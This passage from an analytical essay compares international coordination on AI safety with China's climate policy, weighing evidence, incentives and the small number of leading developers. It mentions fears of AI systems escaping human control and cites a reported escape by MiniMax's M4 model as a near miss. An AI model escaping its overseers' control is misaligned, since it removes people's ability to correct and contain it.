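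The analogy fits the politics best. A demand to slow down sounds like a trap when it comes from a richer rival, and Amodei reinforced that impression by tying the demand to an American lead. Evidence that Chinese agencies gathered about Chinese hospitals and power grids would be harder to dismiss. Chan adds that leaders don't have to expect superintelligence soon to worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control. On this view, Chinese regulators might require serious tests long before Beijing signed a treaty.

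The comparison with climate holds less well for the evidence. The climate assessment could draw on long records of temperature, rainfall and harvests. AI has no comparable record of measured damage, and there can't be one for the worst outcome, because nobody would be able to learn from it. The nearest substitute is a record of near misses. MiniMax's report of its M4 model's escape is the kind of domestic evidence that might persuade a Chinese official, but a handful of incidents is too few to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

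The incentives are also worse for AI than for climate change. A country that cut emissions early could earn money by selling solar panels and batteries to everyone else, whereas one that stopped developing frontier AI might lose both its export market and a military advantage. Each country's emissions cuts help a little even if others do nothing, but a single reckless developer could cause a loss of control despite everyone else's restraint. China's 2011 plan also came 23 years after the UN climate panel was founded, and most people who worry about AI think there is far less time than that.

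AI is easier to coordinate on than climate change in one respect, because a few companies in two countries build most of the strongest models, while climate negotiators need nearly 200 countries and most of the world economy to change. Beijing could copy the useful part of its own precedent by asking the ministries for health, energy and state security to measure the harm current models could do to China. Such a study might be enough to justify mandatory tests and a working hotline, but Chinese leaders would not find a slowdown attractive unless they could also see that American laboratories had stopped.
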